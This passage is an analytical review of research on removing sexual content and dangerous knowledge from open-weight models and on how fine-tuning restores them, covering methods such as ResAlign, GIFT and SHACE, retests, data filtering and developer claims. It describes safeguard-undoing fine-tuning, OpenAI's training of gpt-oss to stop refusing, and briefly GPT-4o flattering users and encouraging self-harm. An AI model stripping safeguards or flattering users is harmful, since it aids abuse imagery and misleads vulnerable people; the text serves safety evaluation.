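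The results of Civitai's ban support Kamachee and colleagues more than the headlines about re-uploads suggest. The 5,000 models that reappeared on Hugging Face are about a tenth of the 50,000 that Civitai deleted. There may have been more, since the archiving was continuing and a reporter found these by checking the Zurich researchers' list. But a teenager who could once have typed a name into Civitai's search box now had to know that an index existed. That is a real obstacle for casual users, though not for members of the communities that share these files.

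Wang and colleagues, by contrast, suggest that makers may have moved to a more tolerant site after Civitai tightened its general content rules on 23 April 2025. The next day, the archive gained a large number of models from Civitai. But bulk copying by the archive would produce the same spike even if no makers had moved. The number of new restricted models on Civitai barely declined, from 451 in April to 446 in May. These counts are also weak evidence, because they cover only a few weeks under the new rules and may omit models that Civitai deleted before the survey.

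The two surveys' counts are not directly comparable because they searched for models in different ways. Hawkins and colleagues used a tag that Civitai provided and counted 34,439 celebrity models on that site alone at the end of 2024. Wang and colleagues searched eight sites for general keywords in May 2026 and found only 935 models of real people, but their method would miss a LoRA labeled only with an actress's name or a deliberately meaningless one. Some of the difference is surely due to the ban. Nobody has published how often people downloaded the re-uploaded models compared with the originals, which would be the most helpful figure.

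A ban on likenesses also removes the models that are easiest to replace. Anyone who can train a LoRA can make a new one from about 20 photographs, and people on 4chan were still sharing hundreds of them, according to the study published in June 2026. The models that supply the sexual content are harder to make well, and the ban doesn't cover them unless they depict somebody real. A year after the ban took effect, Civitai still hosted 10,678 of the models in Wang and colleagues' survey, more than any other site.

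## Training methods meant to survive fine-tuning

Hosting sites can delete a restored model but can't recall the copies people already have. Several research teams have therefore tried to make restoration harder by training resistance to fine-tuning into the weights before release. Some of their models hold up much better than ordinary suppressed ones when the later training is harmless, but it is far less certain that they can resist someone who wants the concept back. A retest in November 2026 found that fairly small changes to how people fine-tune a model removed much of the protection that earlier resistance methods had seemed to offer.

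### Two different aims

These methods aim to produce a model that relearns the removed concept slowly or badly, but that people can still teach harmless subjects, such as their own dog. A model that nobody could fine-tune on anything would also be safe from fine-tuning on nudity, but hobbyists would have little use for it. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also requires that the model work as well as the original before any fine-tuning.

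Researchers pursue a weaker aim, keeping removed capabilities from returning after unrelated training, and a stronger one, resisting deliberate relearning. Relearning is much harder to prevent because training on nudes pushes the weights towards nudity at every step, while training on photographs of a dog does so only incidentally, if at all.

Kim and colleagues, who found that training on cartoons could bring nudity back, suggest a simple way to prevent accidental loss of the suppression. The developer keeps the suppression in a separate LoRA, which the user detaches before fine-tuning and reattaches afterwards, so the new training can't weaken it. This could work well for a company that sells fine-tuning on its own servers, because the company does the reattaching. It doesn't prevent deliberate removal, since someone who has downloaded the weights can leave the LoRA off.

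### Rehearsing the fine-tuning

Most of the other methods treat the task as a problem with two levels. On the inner level, a simulated user fine-tunes a copy of the model. On the outer level, the developer adjusts the original weights so that the simulated user ends up with a worse result. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, write the problem this way for their method, ResAlign. Training looks for the weights θ that make this sum as small as possible:

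H(θ) + αR(θ) + β [H(θ_FT) − H(θ)]

- θ_FT stands for the weights after the simulated user has fine-tuned them.
- H measures harm. It is the model's noise-prediction error on sexual pictures with the sign reversed, so a large error means little harm.
- R measures how far the model's predictions for harmless prompts have drifted from the original model's.
- α and β set how much the second and third terms count.

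Ordinary suppression uses only the first two terms. The third is the harm that fine-tuning brings back. Suppose two candidate models are equally good at harmless pictures. The first model's error on sexual pictures is 0.9 as released and 0.3 after the simulated fine-tuning, while the second's is 0.8 as released and 0.7 after. Without the third term, the first model scores better because its H is lower (−0.9 versus −0.8). With the third term included and β = 1, and leaving R aside, the sum is −0.9 + 0.6 = −0.3 for the first model and −0.8 + 0.1 = −0.7 for the second, so the second scores better.

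One step of the training goes like this:

1. The program copies the current model.
2. It picks some pictures and training settings at random, and fine-tunes the copy briefly.
3. It measures how well the fine-tuned copy handles sexual pictures.
4. It works out which small change to the original weights would have left the copy worse at them.
5. It repeats this for several simulated users, averages the changes, adds those needed for the other terms, and adjusts the original weights slightly.

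The fourth part is the difficult one. Fine-tuning consists of many small updates, each of which depends on the one before, so an exact calculation would have to trace a change in the original weights through all of them. That takes too much memory for a large model. Li, Gu and colleagues instead treat the fine-tuned weights as a compromise between fitting the user's pictures and staying near the starting point:

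θ_FT ≈ the θ′ that minimises L(θ′) + ‖θ′ − θ‖² / 2γ

Here L is the ordinary training error on the user's pictures, and γ sets how far the weights may drift. With this approximation, the program needs only the final fine-tuned weights, not the steps that produced them. The whole training run took about an hour on one data-centre graphics processor.

Li, Gu and colleagues also suggest why the third term helps. An ordinary suppressed model may sit where harm is low but rises steeply once the weights move. They show that if fine-tuning moves the weights by a small, random amount, the third term favours flatter regions, where the same movement has less effect. That assumption roughly fits unrelated training. But someone who trains on nudes moves the weights in one direction and can keep going, so the argument gives little reason to expect protection against deliberate relearning.

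### From IMMA to ResAlign

Zheng and Yeh (2023), in *IMMA*, applied the two-level idea to text-to-image models with the stronger aim. A simulated user trains the model to lower its error on the forbidden concept, while the outer level tries to raise that error. This is meant to make the model a poor starting point for learning the concept. Zheng and Yeh tested the method against attempts to restore suppressed concepts and to teach a model personalised content, and called it "an encouraging first step".

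In *GIFT*, Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025) compared IMMA with their own method and found that IMMA also damaged a model's ability to learn harmless subjects. They point out that a developer using IMMA has to prepare the model separately for each fine-tuning technique.

In *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained models so that related harmless concepts "self-destruct" if someone retrains the removed concept. For nudity, one related concept would be skin. The idea makes sense because fine-tuning taught Stable Diffusion to draw Sprigatito, the Pokémon it had never seen, by recombining things it could already draw. A model that loses those things during relearning has less to build on. The method works only if the damage lasts, and a developer would want to know how reliably it spares people whose pictures merely resemble the removed concept.

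ResAlign is mainly meant to prevent resurgence. Li, Gu and colleagues suppressed sexual content in Stable Diffusion 1.4, then fine-tuned the model on one of two harmless collections. DreamBench++ contains characters, art styles and the like, while DiffusionDB contains pictures people had generated with Stable Diffusion. The table shows the share of pictures in which a detector found sexual content when the prompts came from a standard test set for such content.

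| Model | Before fine-tuning | After DreamBench++ | After DiffusionDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 36.0% | – | – |
| ESD | 6.8% | 16.6% | 22.1% |
| SafeGen | 12.0% | 31.5% | 33.4% |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.8% | 10.4% | 29.8% |
| ResAlign | 0.1% | 1.9% | 6.9% |

ResAlign held up far better than the other methods, but fine-tuning still weakened it. Before fine-tuning, a user would have needed about 2,100 tries for a 95% chance of getting at least one sexual picture, assuming tries are independent. After fine-tuning on DiffusionDB, the user would have needed only about 40. DiffusionDB may be an especially hard test because its pictures were made by Stable Diffusion, and training on them could pull the weights back towards the original model.

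The results were better for the small personal fine-tunes that hobbyists often make. The ResAlign model's rate was 0.2% after DreamBooth training on a dog and 0.3% after LoRA training on Pokémon, compared with more than 30% for the original model after the same training. The ResAlign model also learned these subjects nearly as well as the original. On Stable Diffusion XL, the rate rose from 3.3% to at most 5.9%, and results were similar for two popular community derivatives of XL.

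Most of ResAlign's advantage came from varying the data and settings used in its simulated fine-tuning. In the DreamBench++ test, the rate was 22.7% without simulated fine-tuning and still 18.3% when the simulation always used the same data and settings. Varying the data cut it to 3.2%, and varying the settings as well cut it to 1.9%.

Li, Gu and colleagues also mixed sexual pictures into the fine-tuning data. Once these made up a fifth of the data, most of the rival models came close to the original model's rate. ResAlign's rate also rose, but stayed lower at every proportion. They write that complete resistance to harmful data is "inherently difficult-if not impossible", because anyone can treat the removed ability as a new subject to learn, and these models can learn new subjects well from a few examples.

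### Keeping suppression out of the stable heads

Li, Xiong and colleagues theorize that later training tends to restore a model's most stable attention heads. Their November 2026 method, SHACE, therefore keeps the suppression of a concept out of those heads. It does not simulate a user's fine-tuning during suppression.

The team ranked heads by how stable they stayed in the worst of its harmless fine-tuning runs. It then suppressed the concept with a target much like ESD's, but froze the weights of the 30 most stable heads.

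The table shows the percentage of prompts that produced the concept before and after the team fine-tuned the suppressed model on four photographs of a dog.

| Suppressed concept | Before | After DreamBooth | After LoRA | After Custom Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun | 0 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Van Gogh's style | 0 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Nudity | 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Nudity, with prompts altered to evade suppression | 14 | 26 | 26 | 32 |

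These are among the lowest rates in any test of unrelated fine-tuning, although altered prompts still made the model produce nudity about a quarter to a third of the time. Tripling the length of the DreamBooth training raised the rate for guns only from 6% to 8%, and fine-tuning on a person or a vase instead of a dog gave a rate of 4%. Adding the same head protection to ordinary ESD reduced the rate at which guns returned after DreamBooth from 24% to 10%.

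Protecting some heads clearly helps, since the rate for guns rose from 0% to 34% when the team protected none. But protecting random heads worked about as well on ordinary prompts, so there is only weak evidence that suppression should avoid the stable heads in particular.

SHACE serves only the weaker aim of keeping a concept suppressed when the model is fine-tuned on something unrelated. Every fine-tuning test used a subject unrelated to the suppressed concept. Li, Xiong and colleagues state that SHACE, like other methods that change a model's weights, lacks "general guarantees against explicit relearning".

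### 2,500 steps on sexual images

GIFT, by Abdalla and colleagues, is a more direct attempt at the stronger aim. It also has two levels, but the inner one trains the model on harmless pictures to preserve its ability to generate them, instead of simulating an attacker. The outer level raises the model's error on a small set of forbidden pictures and pushes the network's internal activity towards random noise when it processes them.

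The second part comes from research on language models. A network can produce bad pictures of a concept while its middle layers still hold most of the information needed to draw it. Fine-tuning then only has to reconnect that information to the output. Scrambling the middle layers is meant to leave less to reconnect. Because GIFT doesn't train against any particular fine-tuning technique, its protection should also depend less on predicting which one an attacker will use.

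In the test on sexual content, Abdalla and colleagues used 20 pornographic images for the defence and another 20 to attack Stable Diffusion 1.5. A model suppressed with ESD soon produced explicit pictures again. The GIFT model produced noise or failed pictures at 500, 1,000 and 2,500 steps of fine-tuning, but could still learn harmless subjects. Li, Gu and colleagues cite earlier work in which as few as 20 steps largely undid the suppression in other models.

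Kamachee and colleagues describe this result as resistance to "up to 2,500 steps" of fine-tuning. That is the last point for which Abdalla and colleagues show pictures, not a known breaking point. They report nothing beyond it, so the defence might have failed at 3,000 steps or lasted much longer.

A test on Van Gogh's style suggests how such a defence might weaken. The model produced only noise until about step 600. It then began to reproduce its training pictures, but when asked for a cat in Van Gogh's style, it gave something close to one of those pictures. It had memorised examples without learning to apply the style. If the same happened with sexual content, the model would stop producing noise but would be poor at making new images.

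The evidence for nudity is also thin. It consists mostly of sample pictures, with no rate of explicit images to compare with other methods. The attacker had only 20 images, whereas the maker of Chroma trained on 5 million, and the GIFT experiment doesn't show how the defence would fare against training on that scale. An extra 1,000 steps of training on a harmless prompt about a barn and mountains made the model better at harmless subjects and more resistant to sexual ones. Abdalla and colleagues leave the reason for future work.

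### What later tests found

The broadest retest is the one by Li, Wang and colleagues. They suspected that defences trained against a simulated user would protect mainly against that user. To find out, they took models that earlier teams had protected against learning an artist's style, and fine-tuned them on that style while changing one thing at a time. They measured protection as

protection = 100 × (U_original − U_protected) / U_original

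where U is how closely a model's pictures resemble the artist's style after fine-tuning. If the unprotected model reaches a similarity of 0.60 and the protected one 0.48, the protection is 20. At zero, the protected model learns the style as well as the unprotected one.

The table averages their results over five artists for IMMA and for CLAMP, a 2026 method designed to withstand long fine-tuning. For the last two rows, it uses the largest change they tried.

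| What differed from the original test | IMMA | CLAMP |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.0 | 29.5 |
| Training pictures | 13.3 | 21.3 |
| A training setting | 3.5 | 9.2 |
| Starting weights | 8.1 | 9.6 |

Changing one training setting removed more than four-fifths of IMMA's protection and more than two-thirds of CLAMP's. The unprotected models learned about as well as before, so the drop came from the protected models learning better. For a version of IMMA that covers several artists at once, average protection fell from 20.8 to −5.3, so the protected models learned the styles slightly better than the unprotected ones.

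Preparing for a specific change didn't help much either. When the team trained IMMA against a simulated user with the altered setting, using a milder change than the one in the table, protection averaged 6.0, compared with 6.8 without that preparation. This is a more serious problem than the drop in protection, because training against the missing case is the obvious fix.

These results also show that a defence can look nearly perfect in one training setting and do very little in another. Abdalla and colleagues had found that IMMA models produced only noise during fine-tuning on Van Gogh's style. In the retest, IMMA's protection for the same artist fell from 17.6 to 5.1 when the training setting changed.

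Li, Wang and colleagues tested artists' styles, not nudity, and did not test ResAlign, SHACE or GIFT. ResAlign might do better than IMMA because its training simulates many kinds of user, and its results show how much that variety matters. But the simulated set is finite, and an attacker can look for something outside it.

The outside evidence on ResAlign comes from Li, Xiong and colleagues, who compared it with their own method, SHACE. They used ResAlign to suppress guns, then fine-tuned the model with a technique that ResAlign's training had not included. The share of pictures containing guns rose from 4% to 14%, compared with a rise from 0% to 4% for SHACE. Judging by the percentages, each figure probably comes from 50 pictures. If so, ResAlign's count rose from two pictures to seven, and chance could account for some of the increase.

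In the same study, ResAlign held up well on nudity, the concept it was designed for. Its rate was 12% before fine-tuning on the dog and between 12% and 14% afterwards, with all three common techniques. The starting rate is much higher than the 0.1% reported in the ResAlign paper, probably in part because this test also counts bare feet and bellies. These results are good independent evidence that ResAlign meets the weaker aim, at least for a short fine-tune on a few photographs. Nobody seems to have published an independent test of whether ResAlign, SHACE or GIFT withstands a determined attempt to restore nudity.

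### Use in released models

No developer of a widely used open image model seems to have reported using any of these methods. Kamachee and colleagues checked what the developers of ten popular families of open video models had reported, and found no mention of suppression, training against tampering, or testing a model after harmful fine-tuning. The closest case is Black Forest Labs, which describes targeted fine-tuning to suppress abuse imagery in its later FLUX models and expects this to be hard to undo. It hasn't named the technique, which could be similar to ResAlign or much simpler.

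Compute is probably not the main obstacle to companies using these defences. ResAlign's hour of training is trivial for a company, although it needed up to 56 gigabytes of memory for Stable Diffusion 1.4, and FLUX.2 [dev] is many times larger. SHACE requires a new search for stable heads in every model. A bigger commercial risk is that a defence makes the model worse at learning what customers want to teach it. IMMA clearly did this. ResAlign and SHACE did not in their developers' tests, but those tests covered only a handful of subjects, and a company that advertises its model as a base for fine-tuning would have to be confident about thousands.

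## What a developer can claim about an openly released model

A developer who says that an open-weight model cannot make sexual images is really describing one file, the one on its download page. The case for reading the claim that narrowly has four premises:

1. Anyone who has the weights can train them further.
2. For at least one motivated group, restoring the removed ability costs little.
3. The restored version is good enough to use.
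4. People can copy it freely.

One way to challenge the first premise is to make further training fail. A model protected by GIFT, a defence by Abdalla and colleagues, still produced noise after 2,500 steps of training on sexual images. If a defence like that held up indefinitely, having the weights wouldn't be enough to restore the ability. But nobody has shown that one does, and in a retest of two other defences, changing a single training setting removed most of the protection. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so defences "can only hope to make harmful forms of fine-tuning sufficiently onerous".

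The amount of computing needed to restore a removed ability is open to dispute. The examples range from 16 minutes of fine-tuning for the small models of Creţu and colleagues to more than 6,000 processor hours for Chroma's much broader rebuilding. Only one group has to want the ability enough to supply that computing, and such groups have been easy to find for sexual images. For an ability that hardly anyone wants, there could well be no such group.

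The weakest premise is that the restored version is good enough to use. The experiments mostly checked whether the concept was recognisable, and a developer could fairly say that a model restored only to that level hasn't regained much. But what counts as good enough depends on the user, and a teenager who wants to humiliate a classmate doesn't need flawless anatomy. The good results with artists' styles make the premise likely for nudity too, although results for paintings may not carry over to bodies.

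Hosting sites can hinder copying, as Civitai did when it banned models of real people, but nobody can recall a released model. Casper and colleagues contrast two of OpenAI's language models. After an update in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the closed model GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than 3 million times a month.

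The first two premises are enough to refute a claim that the model "cannot" produce what was removed. How much this matters to anyone other than the person who restored the capability depends on how well the restored version works and whether others copy it. The removal may still have been useful.

### Friction

A removal that someone can undo may still prevent a lot of casual misuse. A small obstacle might stop unskilled teenagers, and Kamachee and colleagues also point out that early releases shape what comes later. LAION-5B, the image dataset used to train Stable Diffusion, came out in March 2022. Researchers reported child abuse material in it in December 2023, and LAION published a cleaned version in August 2024. By then developers had trained many models on the original, and people still use some of them. A first release without safeguards also attracts tools, add-ons and a community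 that a safer successor has to compete with, which fits the history of Stable Diffusion 1.5.

How much it helps to remove a capability depends on how soon a good restored version appears and how easily people can find it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each month 1,000 new people would use a model to make NCII if it could do so as released. Removing the ability stops 95% of them until a good restored version appears, because few can fine-tune a model themselves. After that, it stops only 10%, or 50% if hosting sites keep the restored version hard to find.

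| Restored version appears | How easy it is to find | People stopped in the first year, out of 12,000 |
|---|---|---|
| After 2 months | Easy | 2,900 |
| After 6 months | Easy | 6,300 |
| After 2 months | Hard | 6,900 |

In this example, hiding the restored version helps slightly more than tripling the time before it appears. The real figures could be very different. Nobody seems to have recorded when the first good restored version of a filtered image model appeared, or how many people gave up looking for one.

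I take friction to be a good reason for removing an ability.

Friction does not justify the claim that the ability is gone, because it depends on users and hosting sites as well as on the weights. A developer relying on friction could say that most people won't manage to make the model do X for some time, but would need evidence about people to support that. Friction helps most when the harm adds up from many casual users, and much less when one determined person can do most of the damage.

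### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release is the harm it makes possible beyond what people could already do with other models. If an older, unfiltered model is free to download, removing an ability from a new one may change very little. For example, offenders kept using Stable Diffusion 1.5 after the filtered version 2 came out.

The objection is weaker when the older model is a poor substitute for the new one, as hobbyists' adoption of the video model Wan 2.1 suggests. Kamachee and colleagues cite an Internet Watch Foundation report that the number of photorealistic AI videos of child sexual abuse it discovered rose by 26,362%, or about 265-fold, between 2024 and 2025. The starting number was evidently small, and the count covers only what the charity found. Still, unfiltered image models were available throughout, and they were no substitute for better video models.

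Each developer in turn can also make the same excuse. If each of ten releases is only 5% more capable than the one before, the last is 63% more capable than the starting point. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's pre-release study of gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) warn about this pattern and recommend considering absolute risk as well.

The models that a new release is compared with change quickly. In August 2025, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with the open models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3. Amazon (2026) released its open-weight language model Ergo on 1 December 2026 and compared it with models including Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM 5.3 and Mistral Large 4. A claim that a release adds little risk therefore needs a date and a list of the models used for comparison.

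### Does the lesson carry over to dangerous knowledge?

The best evidence against generalising from image models comes from language models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without material related to biological weapons. To avoid testing dangerous knowledge, they used a public set of questions on related but fairly harmless biology.

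Their filter began with a word list that flagged any document containing at least two suspicious terms. The strict version discarded every flagged document, more than 8% of the total. A milder version used a trained classifier to recheck flagged documents in the last phase of training and restore the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the team saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

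O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens (pieces of words) of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models were still resistant to this training after 10,000 steps, whereas earlier teams had undone other safeguards in a few hundred steps or fewer. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't improve the filtered models' scores on the biology questions. For image models, Friedrich and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning removed most of a filtered model's advantage over one trained on the unfiltered collection.

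The filtered models, however, could still use a passage containing the answer when one was supplied with the question. A suppression method called circuit breaking prevented this, but no model withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied passages. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone with a search tool that finds such passages could read them directly, so the model may add little.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is "not a very large amount" of fine-tuning in absolute terms. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that a run of that length would cost about $50, and say that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100. But the models in the original study were still resistant after 10,000 steps, so $50 is the price of an attack that they withstood. That price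 also assumes that the attacker already has the text to fine-tune on. O'Brien and colleagues note that the dataset and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make.

Maiwald and colleagues experimented with protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words. They removed viral proteins from the training data, then fine-tuned the models on those proteins. Most suitable sequences are public, so the data for this kind of fine-tuning is easy to get.

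In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to improve on filtering, using medical knowledge as a stand-in. They filtered medical documents out of the training text and, after every 50 ordinary training steps, added one step that trained the model to be worse at predicting some of those documents. They then measured how much medical text it took for each model to match an unfiltered one.

| Study | What the filter removed | Further training | Result |
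|---|---|---|---|
| Creţu and colleagues | Pictures of children | 1,000 pictures, 16 minutes | Almost level with the unfiltered model in tries needed |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Text related to biological weapons | 305 million tokens, 10,000 steps | Still resistant at the end |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filter only | Medical text | 0.10 million tokens | Level at predicting medical text |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filter and suppression | Medical text | 2.09 million tokens | Level at predicting medical text |
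| Maiwald and colleagues, largest model | Viral proteins | 12 to 20 processor hours, under $80 | Level at predicting viral proteins |

Suppression during training made recovery take 20 times as many tokens in the largest model that Glarou and Jaggi tested, but the total, 2.09 million, was still only about a ten-thousandth of what that model originally trained on. The huge gap between their filter-only result and the one in *Deep Ignorance* is probably due largely to the different tests. A model can get better at predicting medical prose partly by picking up its vocabulary and style, so better prediction doesn't mean that it can answer medical questions. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, the suppressed model still lagged on medical questions after it had caught up at predicting the text.

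It is also unclear whether removed capabilities are easier to restore in larger models. Creţu and colleagues expected this to be true of image models. Maiwald and colleagues expected the same of protein models but found the reverse. Larger models learned faster, but filtering had left them further behind. *Deep Ignorance* tested only one model size. According to Maiwald and colleagues, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) also found that larger language models lose more of the filtered ability, but the two studies' results differ on whether recovery takes a larger share of the original training as models grow.

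The supply of data explains part of the difference between these cases. Pictures of naked people are plentiful, and a hobbyist needs no training to recognise a suitable one. Viral protein sequences are technical but public. Good text on making a weapon is scarce, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect that collecting it could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require experts.

Success is also much easier to judge in an image than in text. A hobbyist can see at a glance whether fine-tuning has worked, throw away the failures and try again. Someone with no background in biology can't tell a correct laboratory instruction from a plausible wrong one. Even researchers struggle to measure this kind of knowledge. On the original version of the question set that O'Brien and colleagues used, always choosing the longest of four answers scored 46%, against 25% for guessing. They had to remove questions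 that models could answer without reading the question itself. The security game of Creţu and colleagues assumes that an attacker can make unlimited attempts and recognise the one that works, which is much more realistic for nude images than for laboratory instructions.

Far more people want sexual images than biological weapons, so fewer people are likely to restore dangerous biological knowledge to a model and share the result. But a biological attack needs only one successful user, and dangerous capabilities could also return unintentionally. Wallace and colleagues point out that fine-tuning for honest purposes, such as general science, could raise them as a by-product. Maiwald and colleagues similarly found that fine-tuning their largest filtered model only on measurements of non-viral proteins closed 63% of the gap with the original unfiltered model on one viral test, although the same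 training also improved the unfiltered model.

Building a weapon takes many correct steps, most of them away from the computer, while an image is finished once the model generates it. If a model gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time, it gets all ten right only about 35% of the time. Partly removing a model's knowledge of weapons is therefore a more useful safeguard than partly removing its ability to make certain images, as long as the user can't correct the model's mistakes.

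O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which a model learns from a small share of its documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxic language. Drawing nudity falls between the two, because a model can learn much of what it needs, but not all, from ordinary photographs. The results from image models are therefore a reason to test any claimed removal by fine-tuning the model, but a poor basis for predicting the result of a particular test.

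### How developers test

OpenAI ran such a test before releasing gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues played the role of an attacker assumed to have strong technical skills, relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but not the means to train a comparable model from scratch. First they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero. Then they trained it to be as capable as possible in biology, using a web browser, and in hacking, using a computer terminal.

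In biology, the fine-tuned model scored one point above o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time, on one of OpenAI's tests. It scored below o3 on the others. In tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3, and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. It remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In hacking, the extra training made little difference, and no model completed the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI concluded that the release would add little to existing risks, and the results contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

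The comparison with other open models probably overstates how much gpt-oss added, because OpenAI didn't give those models the same harmful fine-tuning. More important for claims about removal, the team never tried adding back the documents it had filtered out, which Wallace and colleagues acknowledge could have improved the model further. They tested how dangerous the model could become with their methods, not whether someone could undo the filter.

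The filter may not have achieved much in the first place. OpenAI had removed some hazardous material and cut several biology datasets by about half. But gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI hadn't cut in this way. Halving a dataset can leave plenty to learn from, since image models learned to imitate artists from a few hundred examples.

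Developers of open video models have reported much less. The table gives the full results of Kamachee and colleagues' review of ten model families. They also wrote to all the developers, and one replied briefly.

| Measure | Model families with any mention, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Filtering sexual content from training data | 2 |
| Suppression or training against tampering | 0 |
| Testing for sexual content | 2 |
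| Testing after harmful fine-tuning | 0 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 |
| Mentioning NCII in the licence | 5 |

One of the two mentions of filtering, and one of the two mentions of testing, came from that reply. Kamachee and colleagues may have missed some reports, because they searched only in English and some of the developers are based outside English-speaking countries. A developer that reported nothing may also still have taken precautions, since disclosing more invites more criticism. The law may change that incentive. An Arkansas act from April 2025 lets the state's attorney general sue the developer of an image generator used to make deepfakes if it lacked "reasonable safeguards".

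*A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), which the language-model developer Thinking Machines published after releasing its Inkling models, acknowledges that a release is irreversible. It proposes safety testing and staged releases. At each stage, the developer would choose the most open option that the evidence supports.

Amazon's announcement of Ergo presents openness as a benefit to customers, who can "customize it with their own data". The benchmark scores it reports for Ergo and rivals such as Mistral Large 4 measure performance at coding and other professional work. They can't show what either model could do once customised. A safety claim about a model sold for customisation has to account for customised versions.

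*TamperBench* (2026) gives developers of language models a common set of tampering attacks, including harmless and harmful fine-tuning, so they no longer have to design such tests from scratch. It tested nine attacks on 21 open-weight models and found that current defences added after the original training largely failed.

### A ladder of claims

"We filtered the training data" describes what a developer did, but Wan 2.1 shows that it may be weak evidence of what the resulting model can do. Claims about a model's capabilities range from modest to ambitious, and each needs its own evidence.

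| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| It does not do X when prompted | Results for direct requests with external filters off, including the number of attempts, the failure rate and the definition of X |
| It does not do X when people try to trick it | The same results for prompts chosen by people and programs, and for uploaded pictures or supplied text, with the number of tries allowed |
| It does not regain X after unrelated fine-tuning | Rates before and after full fine-tuning and LoRA training on several harmless collections, compared with an unfiltered model given the same training |
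| It stays unable to do X after a stated budget of fine-tuning | Deliberate attempts by skilled testers who choose their own methods, with the data, computing power and time they used, and a quality target |

A model can pass a test that looks hard and still fail one that looks easier. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning but answered questions when the prompt included the relevant passage.

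Black Forest Labs' published figures for FLUX.2 support a claim that the model resists tricks. ResAlign and SHACE provide evidence that removal survives unrelated fine-tuning, but only in research models. No developer of a widely used open image model seems to have published evidence for the last claim in the table.

A budget claim is useful even when the testers defeat the safeguard, because it shows how much they had to spend to do so. The claim goes out of date as computing gets cheaper, and a dataset that was expensive to assemble becomes free once somebody shares it. The developer should therefore date the claim and repeat the test when better methods appear.

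Take the claim "This model cannot generate nudity." With invented figures, an honest version might read:

> As of December 2026, with no external filter running, this model drew nudity in 4 of 2,000 images when testers asked for it directly, and in 60 of 2,000 when a program searched for prompts that would work. After the model was fine-tuned on three harmless picture collections, direct requests produced nudity in at most 30 of 2,000 images. Outside testers then tried to restore the ability using 1,000 pictures and one day on a single graphics card. In one comparison out of three, raters judged the resulting nudes as convincing as an unfiltered model's. Nobody tested with more pictures or computing time. Anyone who downloads the weights can repeat this work and share the result.
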